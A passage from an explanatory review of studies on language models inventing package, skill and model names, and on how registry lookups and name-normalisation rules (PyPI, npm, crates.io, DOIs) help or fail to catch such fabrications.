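Churilov looks for the causes in the models. For instance, Python's naming conventions are more varied than npm's, which gives a model more ways to combine parts wrongly. The change of method could explain both reversals just as well. Many Stack Overflow questions can be answered without any package, but the 2024 follow-up questions required one. When Krishna and colleagues took names from imports in January 2025, nine of their 11 models already had higher rates in Python than in JavaScript. Running both methods on the same models would settle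 the matter, but neither study did.

### Recounting 1,394 apparent fabrications

The fourth version of Churilov's paper is also a good record of how an existence check goes wrong. Earlier versions had counted 1,394 fabricated mentions for Claude Haiku 4.5. The recount removed 296 of them, more than a fifth:

| Reason for removal | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Import name of a real package | 189 |
| Package already existed | 51 |
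| Name that no registry would accept | 44 |
| Undecided | 11 |
| Spelling variant of a real name | 1 |
| **Left as fabricated** | **1,098** |

Some names counted as fabrications came from correct code, such as `import cv2`, which loads the package `opencv-python`. Churilov now checks such names against a public table of about 1,157 import names and their packages, and exempts a match only if models used it solely in import statements. If a model ever told the user to install the name, it remains suspect, because the installer fetches whatever package has exactly that name. The table omits rarer packages, so a few correct imports probably still count as fabrications.

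**Existing packages.** These are the cases, described earlier, in which the saved package lists were older than the models' answers.

**Invalid names** contain spaces, line breaks or other things that PyPI and npm forbid. Nobody could register them, so they do not belong in a measure of supply-chain risk, though someone studying how models make mistakes might want to keep them.

Some names remain undecided because the records don't show whether a package with that name existed when the model wrote its answer. When PyPI removes a malicious package, for example, its creation date disappears too. Churilov also sent some prompts in batches and knows only when each batch started and finished, so a package created during a batch could have come before or after the answer.

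**Spelling variants.** One mention differed from a real package's name only in its spelling.

The other four models' rates also fell by about a fifth, and the largest correction for each came from import names. The errors had made each rate too high but had little effect on comparisons between models, since the ranking stayed the same.

Counting distinct names for all five models together gives a fuller picture of where the false rejections came from:

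| Step | PyPI | npm |
|---|---|---|
| Names the earlier versions called fabricated | 2,299 | 1,146 |
| Fragments of code or text mistaken for names | −313 | −383 |
| Invalid names | −81 | −150 |
| Import names of real packages | −54 | – |
| Package existed before the model's answer | −84 | −77 |
| Undecided | −21 | 0 |
| **Fabricated** | **1,746** | **536** |

More than half of the names that had to be removed from the npm list were file paths, template placeholders and similar fragments that the extraction software had misidentified as package names.

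For the new check, Churilov used two sources for each registry. PyPI has one interface that gives details of each package and a simpler one that lists its files. For npm, the second source was deps.dev, an outside database of packages. A name counted as missing only if it was absent from both sources in both rounds of checks, on November 7 and 8. None of the 14,821 requests returned a server error, so temporary faults did not cause any of the undecided cases.

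The live check took place more than six months after the models wrote their answers, so Churilov compared the creation date of every package found with the time of the answer that named it. Without this step, the 25 names that someone registered between April and November would have passed as real. But PyPI's creation date is the date of the oldest file still available, so an old package can look like a new registration if a developer has deleted its first releases.

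A lookup of this kind cannot show whether an existing package is the one the user needs. In *Names Can Hurt*, the study of small models described earlier, the detector flagged 179 package mentions, and about half named packages that were on PyPI. *Names Can Hurt* describes these packages as squats or low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. Churilov's method would generally count their names as real.

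That half is uncertain because some harmless packages also lack the metadata the detector checks for, and `pil` alone accounts for 36 of the 90 mentions.

### Names that all five models invent

All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These names are under 5% of the 2,282 distinct fabricated names in the study but account for 2,699 of the 6,363 fabricated mentions, or 42%. The many names that appear only once or twice are therefore a poor guide to what users are likely to see.

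Of the 104 names, 54 are one edit away from a registered package. These 54 make up 58% of the mentions in the shared set. A similarity match that allows one edit would accept all of them, so it would fail on some of the names that models invent most often.

This is a far higher share than in 2024, when only 13.4% of invented Python names were within two edits of a real one. The figures are not directly comparable, because the 2024 figure covers every invented name and the newer one covers only names that five models all invented. PyPI has also grown from about 573,000 packages to 857,000, so there are more real names close to any given string.

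Pairs of models overlap less than the shared set might suggest. On average, both models in a pair invented 22% of the names that either one invented. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini overlapped the most, sharing 344 of the 1,005 names that either invented, and Churilov can't tell why.

A few of the fabricated names have a clear origin. For example, programmers who use the web framework Ember import a module called `@ember/service`, which comes inside Ember's main package. All five models treated modules like this one as separate packages to install.

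Attackers cannot register every shared name. Socket's review left 12 npm names that outsiders could register, and PyPI's security team reported, without saying which, that its rules left 41 of the Python names open. The widely repeated total of 53 is the sum of these two numbers. Churilov has not recalculated it for the corrected list.

### A natural experiment on registration

Churilov sent the list of shared names privately to PyPI and Socket on April 29, 2026, and the next day accidentally put it in a public code repository, where it stayed accessible until November 7. The other 2,178 invented names remained private. If publication attracts attackers, the published names should have a higher registration rate than the private ones.

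About 1% of the names in both groups gained a package within roughly six months:

| Group | Registered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 1 of 104 | 1.0% |
| Not published | 24 of 2,178 | 1.1% |
| All | 25 of 2,282 | 1.1% |

The two groups differ in more than publication, because names that all five models invent are unusually common. Churilov had therefore planned a narrower comparison before looking at any registry, between the published names and names that exactly four models had invented, matched for length and frequency. Nobody had registered any of the 87 published names in this comparison, while two of the 101 unpublished names had gained a package. The difference is −2.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.9 to +2.5).

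The experiment found no effect of publication, but it could have detected only a very large one. Churilov calculated that the share of published names registered would have had to rise from 1% to about 10.5% for a test of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. If publication had doubled the rate from 1% to 2%, there would still have been a 17% chance of seeing no registrations among 87 names.

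Based on reviews at PyPI and Socket, outsiders could probably register only about half of the published names. The unpublished names may include just as many that outsiders can't register, but neither organisation has reviewed them. Few people may have seen the list, since the archived copy had only 20 downloads.

The 25 registrations were not necessarily attacks. One package contained malware, which npm removed. Another is an empty placeholder that its publisher describes as a reservation, and the package under the published name is also empty. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. Researchers and security teams sometimes register names to keep attackers from using them, and a creation date doesn't show why a name was registered.

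The models also suggested at least 23 names that had already belonged to malicious packages, 13 on npm and ten on PyPI. The count of fabricated names where a package existed at the time of the answer does not include these. The number is small, and deleted packages were a negligible source of names in the 2024 study, but attackers have already used these names. The ten PyPI packages are gone. On npm, an exact lookup still finds all 13 names, because npm replaces the malware it removes with a harmless placeholder under the same name.

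## Experiments with planted names and with agents that search

Researchers can also study induced fabrication by putting a false name in the prompt and seeing whether the model objects. Because they choose the name, they already know it is false and don't have to check thousands of answers against a registry. The method also tests how well the model works as an existence check, since a good answer points out that nothing by that name exists.

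### Requests that no code can satisfy

In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfil as stated. Some ask for impossible algorithms, such as one that counts the distinct items in a stream exactly in a fixed amount of memory. Others name a package, compiler flag or protocol that does not exist, and a smaller group includes misspelled names of real packages. Another 91 requests are solvable controls, which a model that refuses everything would fail. Each control differs from an impossible request by a small edit, such as replacing a fictional package with a real one that does the same job.

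Seventeen open-weight models, ranging from 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters, each answered all 361 requests once. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers. It could see a note explaining why each request was impossible, which may have biased it towards the expected verdict, but its grades matched human labels on 94% of 138 sampled responses.

The models fabricated something in 54% of their responses to impossible requests and refused in 31%. In the other 15%, they gave a sound answer without refusing, for instance by correcting a misspelled name. They wrongly refused only one of 1,547 control requests.

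Larger models did much better on impossible algorithms and contradictory requirements, but only somewhat better on plausible false names:

| Model size | Impossible algorithms and requirements | Plausible false names | npm and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14–32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

A likely reason is that many textbooks explain why certain algorithms can't exist, but nobody publishes a list of packages that don't exist. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models allow a closer comparison because they differ mainly in size. The larger one fabricated less on the impossible tasks (26% against 30%) but no less on the false names (80% against 79%). Size may matter even less than the table suggests, since Dasu and colleagues ran the 12 smaller models in a compressed form that could have worsened their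 results.

Spelling made a large difference. Models fabricated on 14% of the prompts with a misspelled real package name, but on 94% of those with a well-spelled fictional npm package. The contrast is somewhat unfair, because npm had the highest rate of any registry in the study:

| Kind of fictional name | All 17 models | Five largest models |
|---|---|---|
| npm package | 94% | 87% |
| Rust package | 87% | 84% |
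| C header file | 76% | 68% |
| Go module | 63% | 50% |
| Python module | 63% | 50% |
| Java API | 33% | 15% |

Even the Python rate is more than four times the rate for misspellings. The grading also made misspellings easier to pass, since a model passed if it used the correct name, which it could do by default without detecting the mistake. The npm figure comes from only 12 prompts, but ten of those each caused at least 16 of the 17 models to fail.

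Fabrication rates also differed between phrasings, at 64% for requests for an example for internal documentation and 43% for requests from someone learning the language. Each task appeared in only one phrasing, so the difference of 21 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 34) may be due to the tasks rather than the phrasing. If phrasing does have this effect, software that turns work tickets into prompts may get more fabrications than a person asking questions in a chat.

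Two-thirds of the fabrications came without any warning. Another 19% came with a warning that the package might not exist or the task might be impossible, but the model wrote the code anyway. A developer who reads the whole answer could catch these cases, but a tool that extracts only the code would miss them.

MiniMax-M3, the model with the lowest overall fabrication rate, still fabricated on half of the npm and Rust prompts. It described one nonexistent package for cleaning up user-submitted HTML as a Microsoft library, which gives a reader less reason to check. It also left 28 of the 361 requests unanswered, including eight solvable ones, because it ran out of space while reasoning. With eight times the space, it finished 23 of the 28.

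Dasu and colleagues tested no closed models. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, tested commercial coding agents, most of them running closed models. The agents caught obvious misspellings of package names in nearly every run but caught plausible respellings less reliably.

### Fabrications that a registry lookup passes

Dasu and colleagues recommend checking package names against registries while the model writes, which would catch many of the fabrications in their study. Of the fabrications with plausible false names, 77% involved installing, importing or calling something that doesn't exist.

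Another 18% used only real code and put the false name in a comment, a function name or the explanation. For example, a user asks for a program that uses a fictional encryption package, and the model writes ordinary code with Python's built-in tools and explains that this is how the package works. Every import passes a lookup, and the program may run correctly, but the user now believes the package exists. The 18% also includes fictional protocols and language features, which a program can mention without importing anything, so the share for packages alone may be lower.

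A lookup can also find the wrong package. MiniMax-M2.7 told a user to install `pywfm` to read waveform files from an oscilloscope. PyPI has a package with that name, but it is a 2015 tool for factorisation machines, a machine-learning method. The name passes an exact lookup and would also pass Churilov's comparison of dates, because the package is about a decade older than the answer. Only someone who reads the package's description would notice that it can't read these files.

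### Asking what something means and whether it exists

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) measured how much it matters whether a question assumes that a thing exists. It used 62,411 invented terms and names, built by recombining real ones. To invent terms, Jung and Gonen replaced half the words in a real term with other words, some of them made by joining fragments, so "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry". To invent names of events and the like, they joined a common pattern such as "Methods in" to rarer words from the same category, which gave "Methods in Intelligent Human". They discarded anything that appeared in Dolma, a text collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens.

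Six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered questions about all of these. They treated an invented thing as real in 33.4% of responses when asked what it means, and in 16.2% when asked whether it exists. Across all question types, the rate ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B.

The gap was often wider for the larger and reasoning models, which Jung and Gonen tested on a subset:

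| Model | Terms: does it exist? | Terms: what does it mean? | Names: does it exist? | Names: what does it refer to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 20B, low reasoning | 4% | 55% | 5% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (distilled) | 9% | 67% | 15% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18% | 33% | 22% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% | 29% | 29% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro is an exception, because the direct question did not help it with names. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the levels are weak evidence about current ones.

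Asking separately whether something exists is therefore usually a better check than waiting for the model to flag a fabrication unprompted, but it also produces false rejections. The models that most often declined to describe invented things also declined more often to describe real ones.

Models have the most trouble with rare names. Across models and question types, the rate at which models declined to answer about invented things correlated strongly with the rate for rare real things (0.76) and only weakly with the rate for common ones (0.32). A model's answer thus seems to depend partly on how often the name appeared in its training data. This is a serious weakness in an existence check, because people rarely need to check whether a famous package exists.

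### Agents that recommend skills

Agent skills are a harder test because most models had little chance to learn their names. Anthropic published the standard for these instruction files in December 2025, after the training cutoffs of most then-current models.

For *Skills That Don't Exist*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent 15,000 prompts to 12 configurations (four models used directly and eight agents). A third of the prompts came from questions on Stack Exchange, Reddit and Hacker News. The researchers built the other 10,000 from descriptions of popular skills, so each of those has a correct answer. The prompts told the systems to leave the list of skills empty if they were unsure. Every configuration could search the web and had instructions to, except Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data were recent enough to cover the standard.

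Yuan and colleagues checked each name against an index of several skill directories, then searched GitHub for a matching skill file. A name counted as fabricated only if both searches failed. The share of distinct names that were fabricated ranged from 6.5% to 62.0%:

| Configuration | Fabricated, per distinct name | Prompts with no skill named |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, used directly | 6.5% | 52.5% |
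| GPT-5.4-mini in the agent OpenCode | 23.3% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini in the agent OpenClaw | 25.5% | 56.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 34.6% | 90.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, no web search | 36.7% | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, used directly | 49.4% | 26.6% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, used directly | 51.4% | 46.0% |
| Ministral-3 8B in OpenCode | 62.0% | 81.8% |

Claude Code named no skill for nine prompts in ten, but a third of the names it did give were false. GPT-5.4-mini's rate of false names was roughly four times as high inside an agent as on its own.

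The mean rate was 43.1% on forum questions and 29.4% on prompts built from real skills. Many forum questions have no matching skill, so the right response to those was an empty list. But systems also invented names on the prompts built from real skills, where a real name was available.

These rates look much worse than those for packages. Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' ignorance of skills, but part of it probably comes from how names were counted. The package studies counted every mention, whereas here each distinct name counts once, however often a system recommends it. If real names recur more often than invented ones, counting distinct names raises the rate.

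The published totals also conflict. The fabricated names from the 12 configurations add up to 18,338, but the paper's later analyses use 5,669 distinct names, of which only 410 came from more than one configuration. Even if all 12 configurations had produced each of those 410 names, the total could not exceed 10,179. The smaller set may have passed a stricter check, which would make the rates above too high, so they are best treated as rough figures.

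Open skill directories barely check who publishes, so Yuan and colleagues consider it practical for an attacker to register fabricated names in advance. A test with a harmless skill supported this.

### Why web search passed invented names

Most of the fabricated names either described a general capability, such as working with files, in the hyphenated style of real skills, or used the name of a well-known product, such as a code editor or a browser extension. A web search for either kind returns plenty of relevant pages because the capability or product is real. But those pages don't show that anyone has published a skill under that name, and the agent needed to know whether a registry listed it.

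Jung and Gonen observed the opposite with their invented terms. Chatbots that searched the web often recognised that a term did not exist, probably because the search found nothing. The results differ because Jung and Gonen had selected strings that appeared nowhere in a huge text collection, while invented skill names consist of ordinary words and famous brands. An empty search result is useful evidence that an unusual term does not exist, but a search for a name made of common words will almost always return something.

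The skill study doesn't show how much searching helped, because no model ran both with and without search. Claude Opus 4.7, the only one without search, had a lower rate than two of the three models that searched directly, but it had also learned more about skills during training.

Changing the randomness of the output made little difference. When the researchers described the real skill `monitoring-cpu-usage` to GLM-4.5 at several temperatures, it alternated between two paraphrases of the skill's purpose and never gave the actual name. Names that recurred across runs could also be invented. For prompts where Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented a name, it gave its most frequent invention in 7.8 of ten runs on average.

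Of the 5,669 invented skill names, 851 (15.0%) matched real packages, 418 on PyPI and 433 on npm, so they would pass a lookup in the wrong registry. Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign that models fall back on package names they have already learned. Some of the matches must be coincidences, since many skills and packages describe their purpose in the same few words.

The names that more than one configuration invented fit their explanation better. Of these 410 names, 126 (31%) were real packages, compared with 14% of the names that only one configuration invented. But short generic names could produce the same pattern, because they are both easier to invent and more likely to be taken already.

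### Models as judges of skill names

Yuan and colleagues also asked seven models whether particular skills existed, mixing real names with confirmed fabrications. They scored the answers by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of real names accepted and the share of false names rejected. Always answering no scores 50%, as does guessing at random.

The models rejected nearly all skill names, real or false. When judging names from their own earlier output, they rejected about 91% of the false ones but accepted only 10% of the real ones, for a balanced accuracy of 51%. Their balanced accuracy on names from other models' output was 53%. Using such a model as a filter would block most fabrications, but also about 90% of real skills.

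The paper gives only weak evidence for its claim that a model can't detect its own errors because the same habits produce both the name and the verdict. Overall accuracy was lower on a model's own names, at 32% against 47% in the other test, but more of those names were real (roughly 73% against 58%, estimated from the published rates). A judge that rejects nearly everything will score worse when more of the names are real, and this accounts for most of the gap.

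A better explanation seems to be that the models didn't know the registry. Most of the models that judged Python package names in the 2024 study did far better, even on names they had invented themselves. They had probably seen the real packages many times in training, whereas most models in the skill study had never seen a skill. The reluctance of the models in the skill study to accept real skills also matches what Jung and Gonen found for rare concepts.

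### Edit distance in small and large registries

Security tools often look for misspellings by flagging any name within one or two edits of a popular one. Yuan and colleagues measured the distance from each invented skill name to the closest of 22,805 real skills and found a median of six edits. Only 9.3% of the invented names were close enough for a typical filter to flag.

Churilov's result for packages looks like the reverse, since about half of the 104 names that all five models invented were one edit from a real package. The two findings are compatible, partly because they come from very different comparisons:

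| Study | Invented names | Real names compared | Close to a real name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, skills | 5,669, from any configuration | 22,805 | 9.3% within a typical filter's reach |
| Spracklen and colleagues, Python packages | 76,489, from any model | about 573,000 | 13.4% within two edits |
| Churilov, Python and JavaScript packages | 104, from all five models | 857,000 on PyPI and about 4.2 million on npm | 52% within one edit, 78% within two |

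As with packages, a larger catalogue would bring the nearest real name closer. The catalogue used here was small, whereas one directory, SkillsMP, lists more than 1.7 million skills. Measured against that full list, the median distance could well be lower than six. The distance also depends on which invented names are measured. The 2024 package study covered all the invented names, as the skill study did, and its figures are much closer to those for skills.

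Skill names are also long. In several examples in the skill study, a model kept most of a real skill's name and added or changed a word. Adding a ten-letter word and its hyphen takes eleven edits, so a name can be many edits from the original even when a person would still see the resemblance.

The studies also point to opposite risks in judging a name by how close it is to a real one. A misspelling filter flags close names, so it misses invented skill names that resemble no real name, whereas a lenient lookup accepts close names as matches, including invented package names that happen to resemble a real one. No single distance threshold fixes both problems, because raising it makes the filter catch more invented names but also flag more real ones, and makes the lookup accept more invented names.

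### Giving the model a list of real names

Yuan and colleagues tried several ways to reduce fabrication, including having a model review its own suggestions and remove any it couldn't verify. Averaged over four open models, this lowered the fabrication rate only from 40.8% to 33.2%, while the share of prompts for which the models named no skill rose from 73.9% to 87.4%. For Ministral-3 8B, the fabrication rate among the few remaining names went up.

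Accepting a name only if two configurations produced it removed 92.8% of the distinct fabricated names, but also more than half of the real ones. The 7.2% of fabricated names that passed would let through 15.3% of the fabricated recommendations, because names that configurations share are recommended more often.

Retrieval grounding, which gives a model real names to choose from, worked far better. For each prompt, the researchers' software found the ten real skills whose names and descriptions were closest in meaning to the request. It listed those skills' names before the question and told the model to recommend only from that list. On 2,000 prompts, the average share of distinct names that were fabricated fell from 40.8% to 3.2%.

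The researchers also measured how often each model named the correct skill when one existed:

| Model | Fabricated, without list | Fabricated, with list | Correct skill, without list | Correct skill, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3 8B | 61.3% | 1.6% | 1.7% | 12.9% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 46.4% | 10.0% | 2.2% | 15.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 32.5% | 0.9% | 16.5% | 10.0% |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 30B | 22.8% | 0.6% | 20.7% | 16.0% |

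The list helped the two weaker models find the right skill but made the two stronger ones worse at it. With the list, no model was right more than 16.0% of the time.

With grounding, the models mostly replaced invented names with real ones, many of which were not the skill the prompt described but would still pass an existence check. Yuan and colleagues say that grounding makes agents safer mainly because they answer less, but their averages don't support this, since the share of prompts with no skill named fell slightly, from 73.9% to 68.0%.

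The scores may be low because the search left the right skill out of the ten or because the model overlooked it, and the published rates combine both. Every name on the list was real, so the remaining fabrications came from models ignoring the instruction to choose from it. Granite did this most often.

Grounding also depends on the quality of the index. Someone has to keep it up to date, and if it draws on an open directory, it will include whatever an attacker has published there.

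## How lookups compare names, and what normalisation gets wrong

Most registries ignore some differences in spelling, such as capitalisation, when they compare names, and each has its own rules. A tool that checks names has to follow the rules of the registry it is checking. Otherwise it may reject a name that installs correctly or accept one that doesn't exist.

### PyPI's rule

PyPI's rule, which lowercases a name and turns each run of hyphens, underscores and dots into one hyphen, takes one line of Python in the Python Packaging User Guide:

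```
re.sub(r"[-_.]+", "-", name).lower()
```

For example, `ruamel.yaml` is a real package for working with YAML, a format for configuration files. Normalisation replaces the dot with a hyphen, giving `ruamel-yaml`. `Ruamel_YAML` and `ruamel-.-yaml` also become `ruamel-yaml`, so all four spellings name the same package. `ruamelyaml` would be a different name, because the rule always leaves a hyphen where there were separators.

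A tool that skips normalisation will reject real names. The Linux distribution Fedora labels its software with the names of the Python projects it contains. Fedora 36 listed one project under both its usual name, `ruamel.yaml`, and its normalised name, `ruamel-yaml`. Under bcotton's *Change proposal*, which Fedora accepted, later versions list only `ruamel-yaml`, so a tool that searches those labels for `ruamel.yaml` without normalising it finds nothing.

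The result of a lookup can also depend on which program makes it. CodeArtifact, Amazon's package-hosting service, stores only normalised names. According to AWS's *Python package name normalization*, the installer `pip` accepts other spellings, but requests to the service's own interface must use the normalised one. A developer could therefore install a package using a spelling that fails when a checking tool looks it up through that interface.

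PyPI also requires names to contain only unaccented letters, digits, dots, hyphens and underscores, and to start and end with a letter or digit. A tool can reject any other name without contacting the registry. Until August 2025, the guide's suggested test for valid names wrongly accepted names ending in a line break, and tools that copied it may still do so.

### npm, crates.io and DOIs

On npm, `JSONStream` and `jsonstream` are different packages. According to npm's December 2017 post *New Package Moniker rules*, new names can't contain capitals, but older packages keep theirs.

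The post also introduced a rule that compares package names with their punctuation removed. npm refuses a new name if it matches an existing one in this form. Because `react-native` exists, nobody can publish a variant with a dot, an underscore or no separator. npm also refuses `js-on-stream` because `jsonstream` exists.

This rule applies to publishing, not to lookups. npm won't let anyone publish `js-on-stream`, but it doesn't treat that name as another spelling of `jsonstream`, so trying to install `js-on-stream` should fail. The rule covers only new packages, so some pairs of older packages may still have names that differ only in punctuation.

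The Rust registry, crates.io, makes a similar distinction. According to The Cargo Book's *Index Format*, it refuses a new name that differs from an existing one only in capitalisation or in swapping hyphens and underscores. But Cargo, the program that downloads Rust packages, treats hyphens and underscores as different. According to a post in *Package and crate naming convention*, a discussion on Rust's user forum, asking Cargo for `serde-json` or `actix_web` produces an error because the real packages are `serde_json` and `actix-web`.

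The registry's website and programming interface have been more lenient than Cargo. In *Accept hyphen in crate name in place of underscore*, dtolnay (2016) reported that both accepted hyphens for packages spelled with underscores. If they still do, a checker that uses the programming interface will pass some names that Cargo can't find.

The case of unaccented letters doesn't matter in a DOI. The system converts these letters to capitals at registration, so `10.123/ABC` and `10.123/AbC` are the same identifier. The DOI Foundation's *Case Insensitivity of the DOI Name* restricts this rule to ASCII characters, so two DOIs that differ only in the case of an accented letter may be distinct. This shouldn't happen at Crossref, which allows only unaccented letters, digits and seven punctuation marks in the part of a DOI that publishers choose.

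Punctuation in a DOI affects whether a lookup succeeds. According to Crossref's *Constructing your DOIs*, the only approved hyphen is the ordinary keyboard one. If a word processor changes it to a dash, a lookup of the altered string will fail even though the DOI is real. A full stop at the end of a reference is also a problem because it may belong to the DOI or to the sentence. Crossref's *Ticket of the month* (2025) asks publishers not to end DOIs with special characters.

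Many references give a DOI as a web address, which begins with the address of the resolver, the server that redirects readers to the document. IANA, the body that coordinates internet names and numbers, specifies that the resolver's address isn't part of the identifier. Some characters also change form in a web address, so `10.1000/456#789` becomes `https://doi.org/10.1000/456%23789`. A checker has to remove the resolver's address and restore the original characters before it compares the DOI with a list.

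| Registry | Capitals | Punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI | Ignored | Each run of hyphens, underscores and dots counts as one hyphen |
| npm | Significant in old names, forbidden in new ones | Significant in lookups, ignored when npm checks a new name for conflicts |
| crates.io | Ignored when it checks a new name for conflicts | Hyphens and underscores conflict in new names, but Cargo tells them apart |
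| Crossref DOIs | Ignored | Significant |

Crossref recommends random DOI suffixes (the part after the slash) and advises against sequences, dates, page numbers and journal initials. One reason is that software may treat a sequence as a pattern and predict DOIs that nobody has registered. This warning is about services and tools in general, but it applies equally to a language model that has seen many DOIs from the same journal.

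### When normalisation merges different names

Applying one registry's naming rule to another registry's names causes errors. If a tool lowercases npm names, it treats `JSONStream` and `jsonstream` as one package. If it also removes punctuation, as npm does when checking new names, it will match an invented `js-on-stream` to `jsonstream` and report that the invented package exists, even though npm prevents anyone from creating it.

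Attackers have also used names that differ only in punctuation. deps.dev's *Finding similar package names* describes a malicious imitation of the Rust package `rust_decimal` whose name left out the underscore. The crates.io rule against swapping hyphens and underscores doesn't cover omitting them. A checker that removed all punctuation would have matched the malicious package to the genuine one and passed it.

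Punctuation can carry meaning in names that contain version numbers. Removing the dot makes version 2.5 indistinguishable from version 25. PyPI's rule avoids this by replacing the dot with a hyphen, but it can still merge "2.5" with "2-5", which might mean version 2 with 5 billion parameters.

A lookup tool is therefore safer if it uses normalisation to find a candidate and then reports the registered spelling to the user. The user can then see that the tool matched a different string, and can install the package under its registered spelling.

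### Why import names differ from install names

No spelling rule can turn every Python import name into the right package name. According to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Distribution package vs. import package*, Pillow began as a fork (a separately maintained copy) of an older image library called PIL. Its developers kept the import name `PIL` so that programmers could switch without rewriting their code, but the package needed a new name on PyPI.

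PyPI enforces no link between install names and import names. Install names must be unique on PyPI, but several packages can provide the same import name. One package can also provide several import names, as `attrs` does with `attrs` and the older `attr`. The guide advises against installing `foo` just because a program contains `import foo`, since the package with that name may be unrelated or malicious.

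Import names, unlike package names, are case-sensitive and can't contain hyphens, so programmers use underscores to separate words. Replacing underscores with hyphens often gives the right package name, but it won't turn `sklearn` into `scikit-learn`.

A checker can match import names to packages by using a table of known pairs, as Churilov did in the recount of package fabrications, or by inspecting the files inside each package. Cannon (2025), in *PEP 794*, proposed letting projects declare their import names in their published metadata, so the entry for `scikit-learn` could list `sklearn`. Python's developers accepted the proposal in September 2025. The declaration is optional, so a missing entry doesn't prove that an import is invented.

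Declaring an import name doesn't prove that it belongs to the package, either, because anyone who publishes a package can claim a popular import name. Cannon advises that tools treat declarations as potentially inaccurate or malicious. The declarations may still help find suspicious packages, since an obscure project that declares the same import names as a famous one is worth checking.

Some import names share a prefix on purpose. The package `azure-mgmt-search` provides `azure.mgmt.search`, but several packages can use the prefixes `azure` and `azure.mgmt`, which are called namespaces. Churilov reduced each Python import to its first part before checking it. This shortens `azure.mgmt.search` to `azure`, which doesn't show which Azure package the program needs.

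Rust has a more regular version of the same problem. Under Rust's *RFC 0940*, Cargo replaces hyphens with underscores when it passes a package's name to the compiler, unless the developer has chosen a different name. The package `actix-web` appears as `actix_web` in code. A checker can't recover the package's name from the code alone, because some packages, such as `serde_json`, already have an underscore in their names. It has to try both forms against the registry.

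### One edit can mean a typo or another model

Model names show why similarity is a poor test of existence. Alibaba never released a "qwen3-72b", a name that comes up again in the evidence on model names. It is one edit from the real `qwen3-32b`, because replacing the 7 with a 3 turns one into the other. But real Qwen3 names are just as close together:

| Names compared | Edits | Relationship |
|---|---|---|
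| `qwen3-32b` and `qwen3-72b` | 1 | Real and fabricated |
| `qwen3-4b` and `qwen3-14b` | 1 | Both real |
| `qwen3-4b` and `qwen3-8b` | 1 | Both real |
| `qwen3-14b` and `qwen3-32b` | 2 | Both real |
| `qwen3-32b` and `qwne3-32b` | 2 | Real name and a typing mistake |

Suppose a checker's saved list contains `qwen3-4b`, `qwen3-8b` and `qwen3-32b` but not the real name `qwen3-14b`. That name and the fabricated `qwen3-72b` are each one edit from the nearest name on the list, so no edit-distance threshold accepts the real name and rejects the fabricated one. Requiring an exact match rejects both, and allowing one edit accepts both.

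With a complete list, an exact match would separate the two correctly. It would also reject `qwne3-32b`, even though the user clearly meant the real model and just swapped two letters. Accepting this typo requires a distance threshold of two, because Levenshtein distance counts a swap as two substitutions. That threshold also accepts `qwen3-72b`, which is only one substitution from a real name.

A filter that flags unfamiliar names within one edit of a known model would catch `qwen3-72b`, but it would also flag `qwen3-14b` if that model was missing from its list. Normalisation doesn't help, because all the names in the table already use lowercase letters and a single hyphen.

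Edit distance treats every character alike, but a wrong letter in "qwen" is probably a typo, while a different digit in the size usually means a different model. A checker could compare the family, version and size separately and allow typos only in the family name. It would still need a complete list of sizes to determine that Qwen3 has a 32b model but no 72b one.

### Aliases and redirects

Some valid names don't always lead to the same thing. `deepseek-chat`, a name that developers used to call the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, was a moving alias. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) lists 11 changes to the model behind it between May 2024 and April 2026, including these:

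| Date | Model behind `deepseek-chat` |
|---|---|
| September 5, 2024 | V2.5 |
| December 26, 2024 | V3 |
| August 21, 2025 | V3.1, without extended reasoning |
| December 1, 2025 | V3.2, without extended reasoning |
| April 24, 2026 | V4 Flash, without extended reasoning |

DeepSeek scheduled the name for withdrawal on July 24, 2026. Until then, an existence check would have passed the name every time without showing which model answered.

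Churilov's study called DeepSeek through this alias between April 22 and 28, 2026. Churilov lists the model as V3.2 but notes that responses from the same period carried the identifier `deepseek-v4-flash`. DeepSeek dates the switch to the third day of the collection. Depending on when the requests ran, some or all of the answers credited to V3.2 may have come from V4 Flash.

DeepSeek also redirects the names of retired models. It withdrew V4 Flash in September 2026 but temporarily routed `deepseek-v4-flash` to the newer V4.1 Flash so that existing programs would keep working. A request with the old name would succeed, but the response would come from V4.1 Flash. When DeepSeek merged its chat and coding models in September 2024, it pointed both old names to the combined model.

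Other valid names expire. DeepSeek offered one version of V3.2 at a temporary web address for two weeks in December 2025. A program that used the address then was correct, but a check in January would have failed. A checker without a record of past addresses may not be able to distinguish an expired address from an invented one.

Renaming a package can leave two valid names instead of a redirect. In *How can we handle package renaming?*, Jones (2014) told Python developers that PyPI had no way to rename a project. Maintainers who asked for a rename had to publish under both names and promote only the new one. A model that had learned the old name could therefore suggest a package that still existed, even if its maintainers wanted people to use the new one.

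DOIs are designed to redirect. A DOI stays the same when an article moves to another website or publisher, and the publisher updates the address behind it. According to Crossref, the owner of a DOI may therefore differ from the owner of its prefix, the number before the slash. A mismatch between the prefix and the current publisher is not evidence of fabrication.

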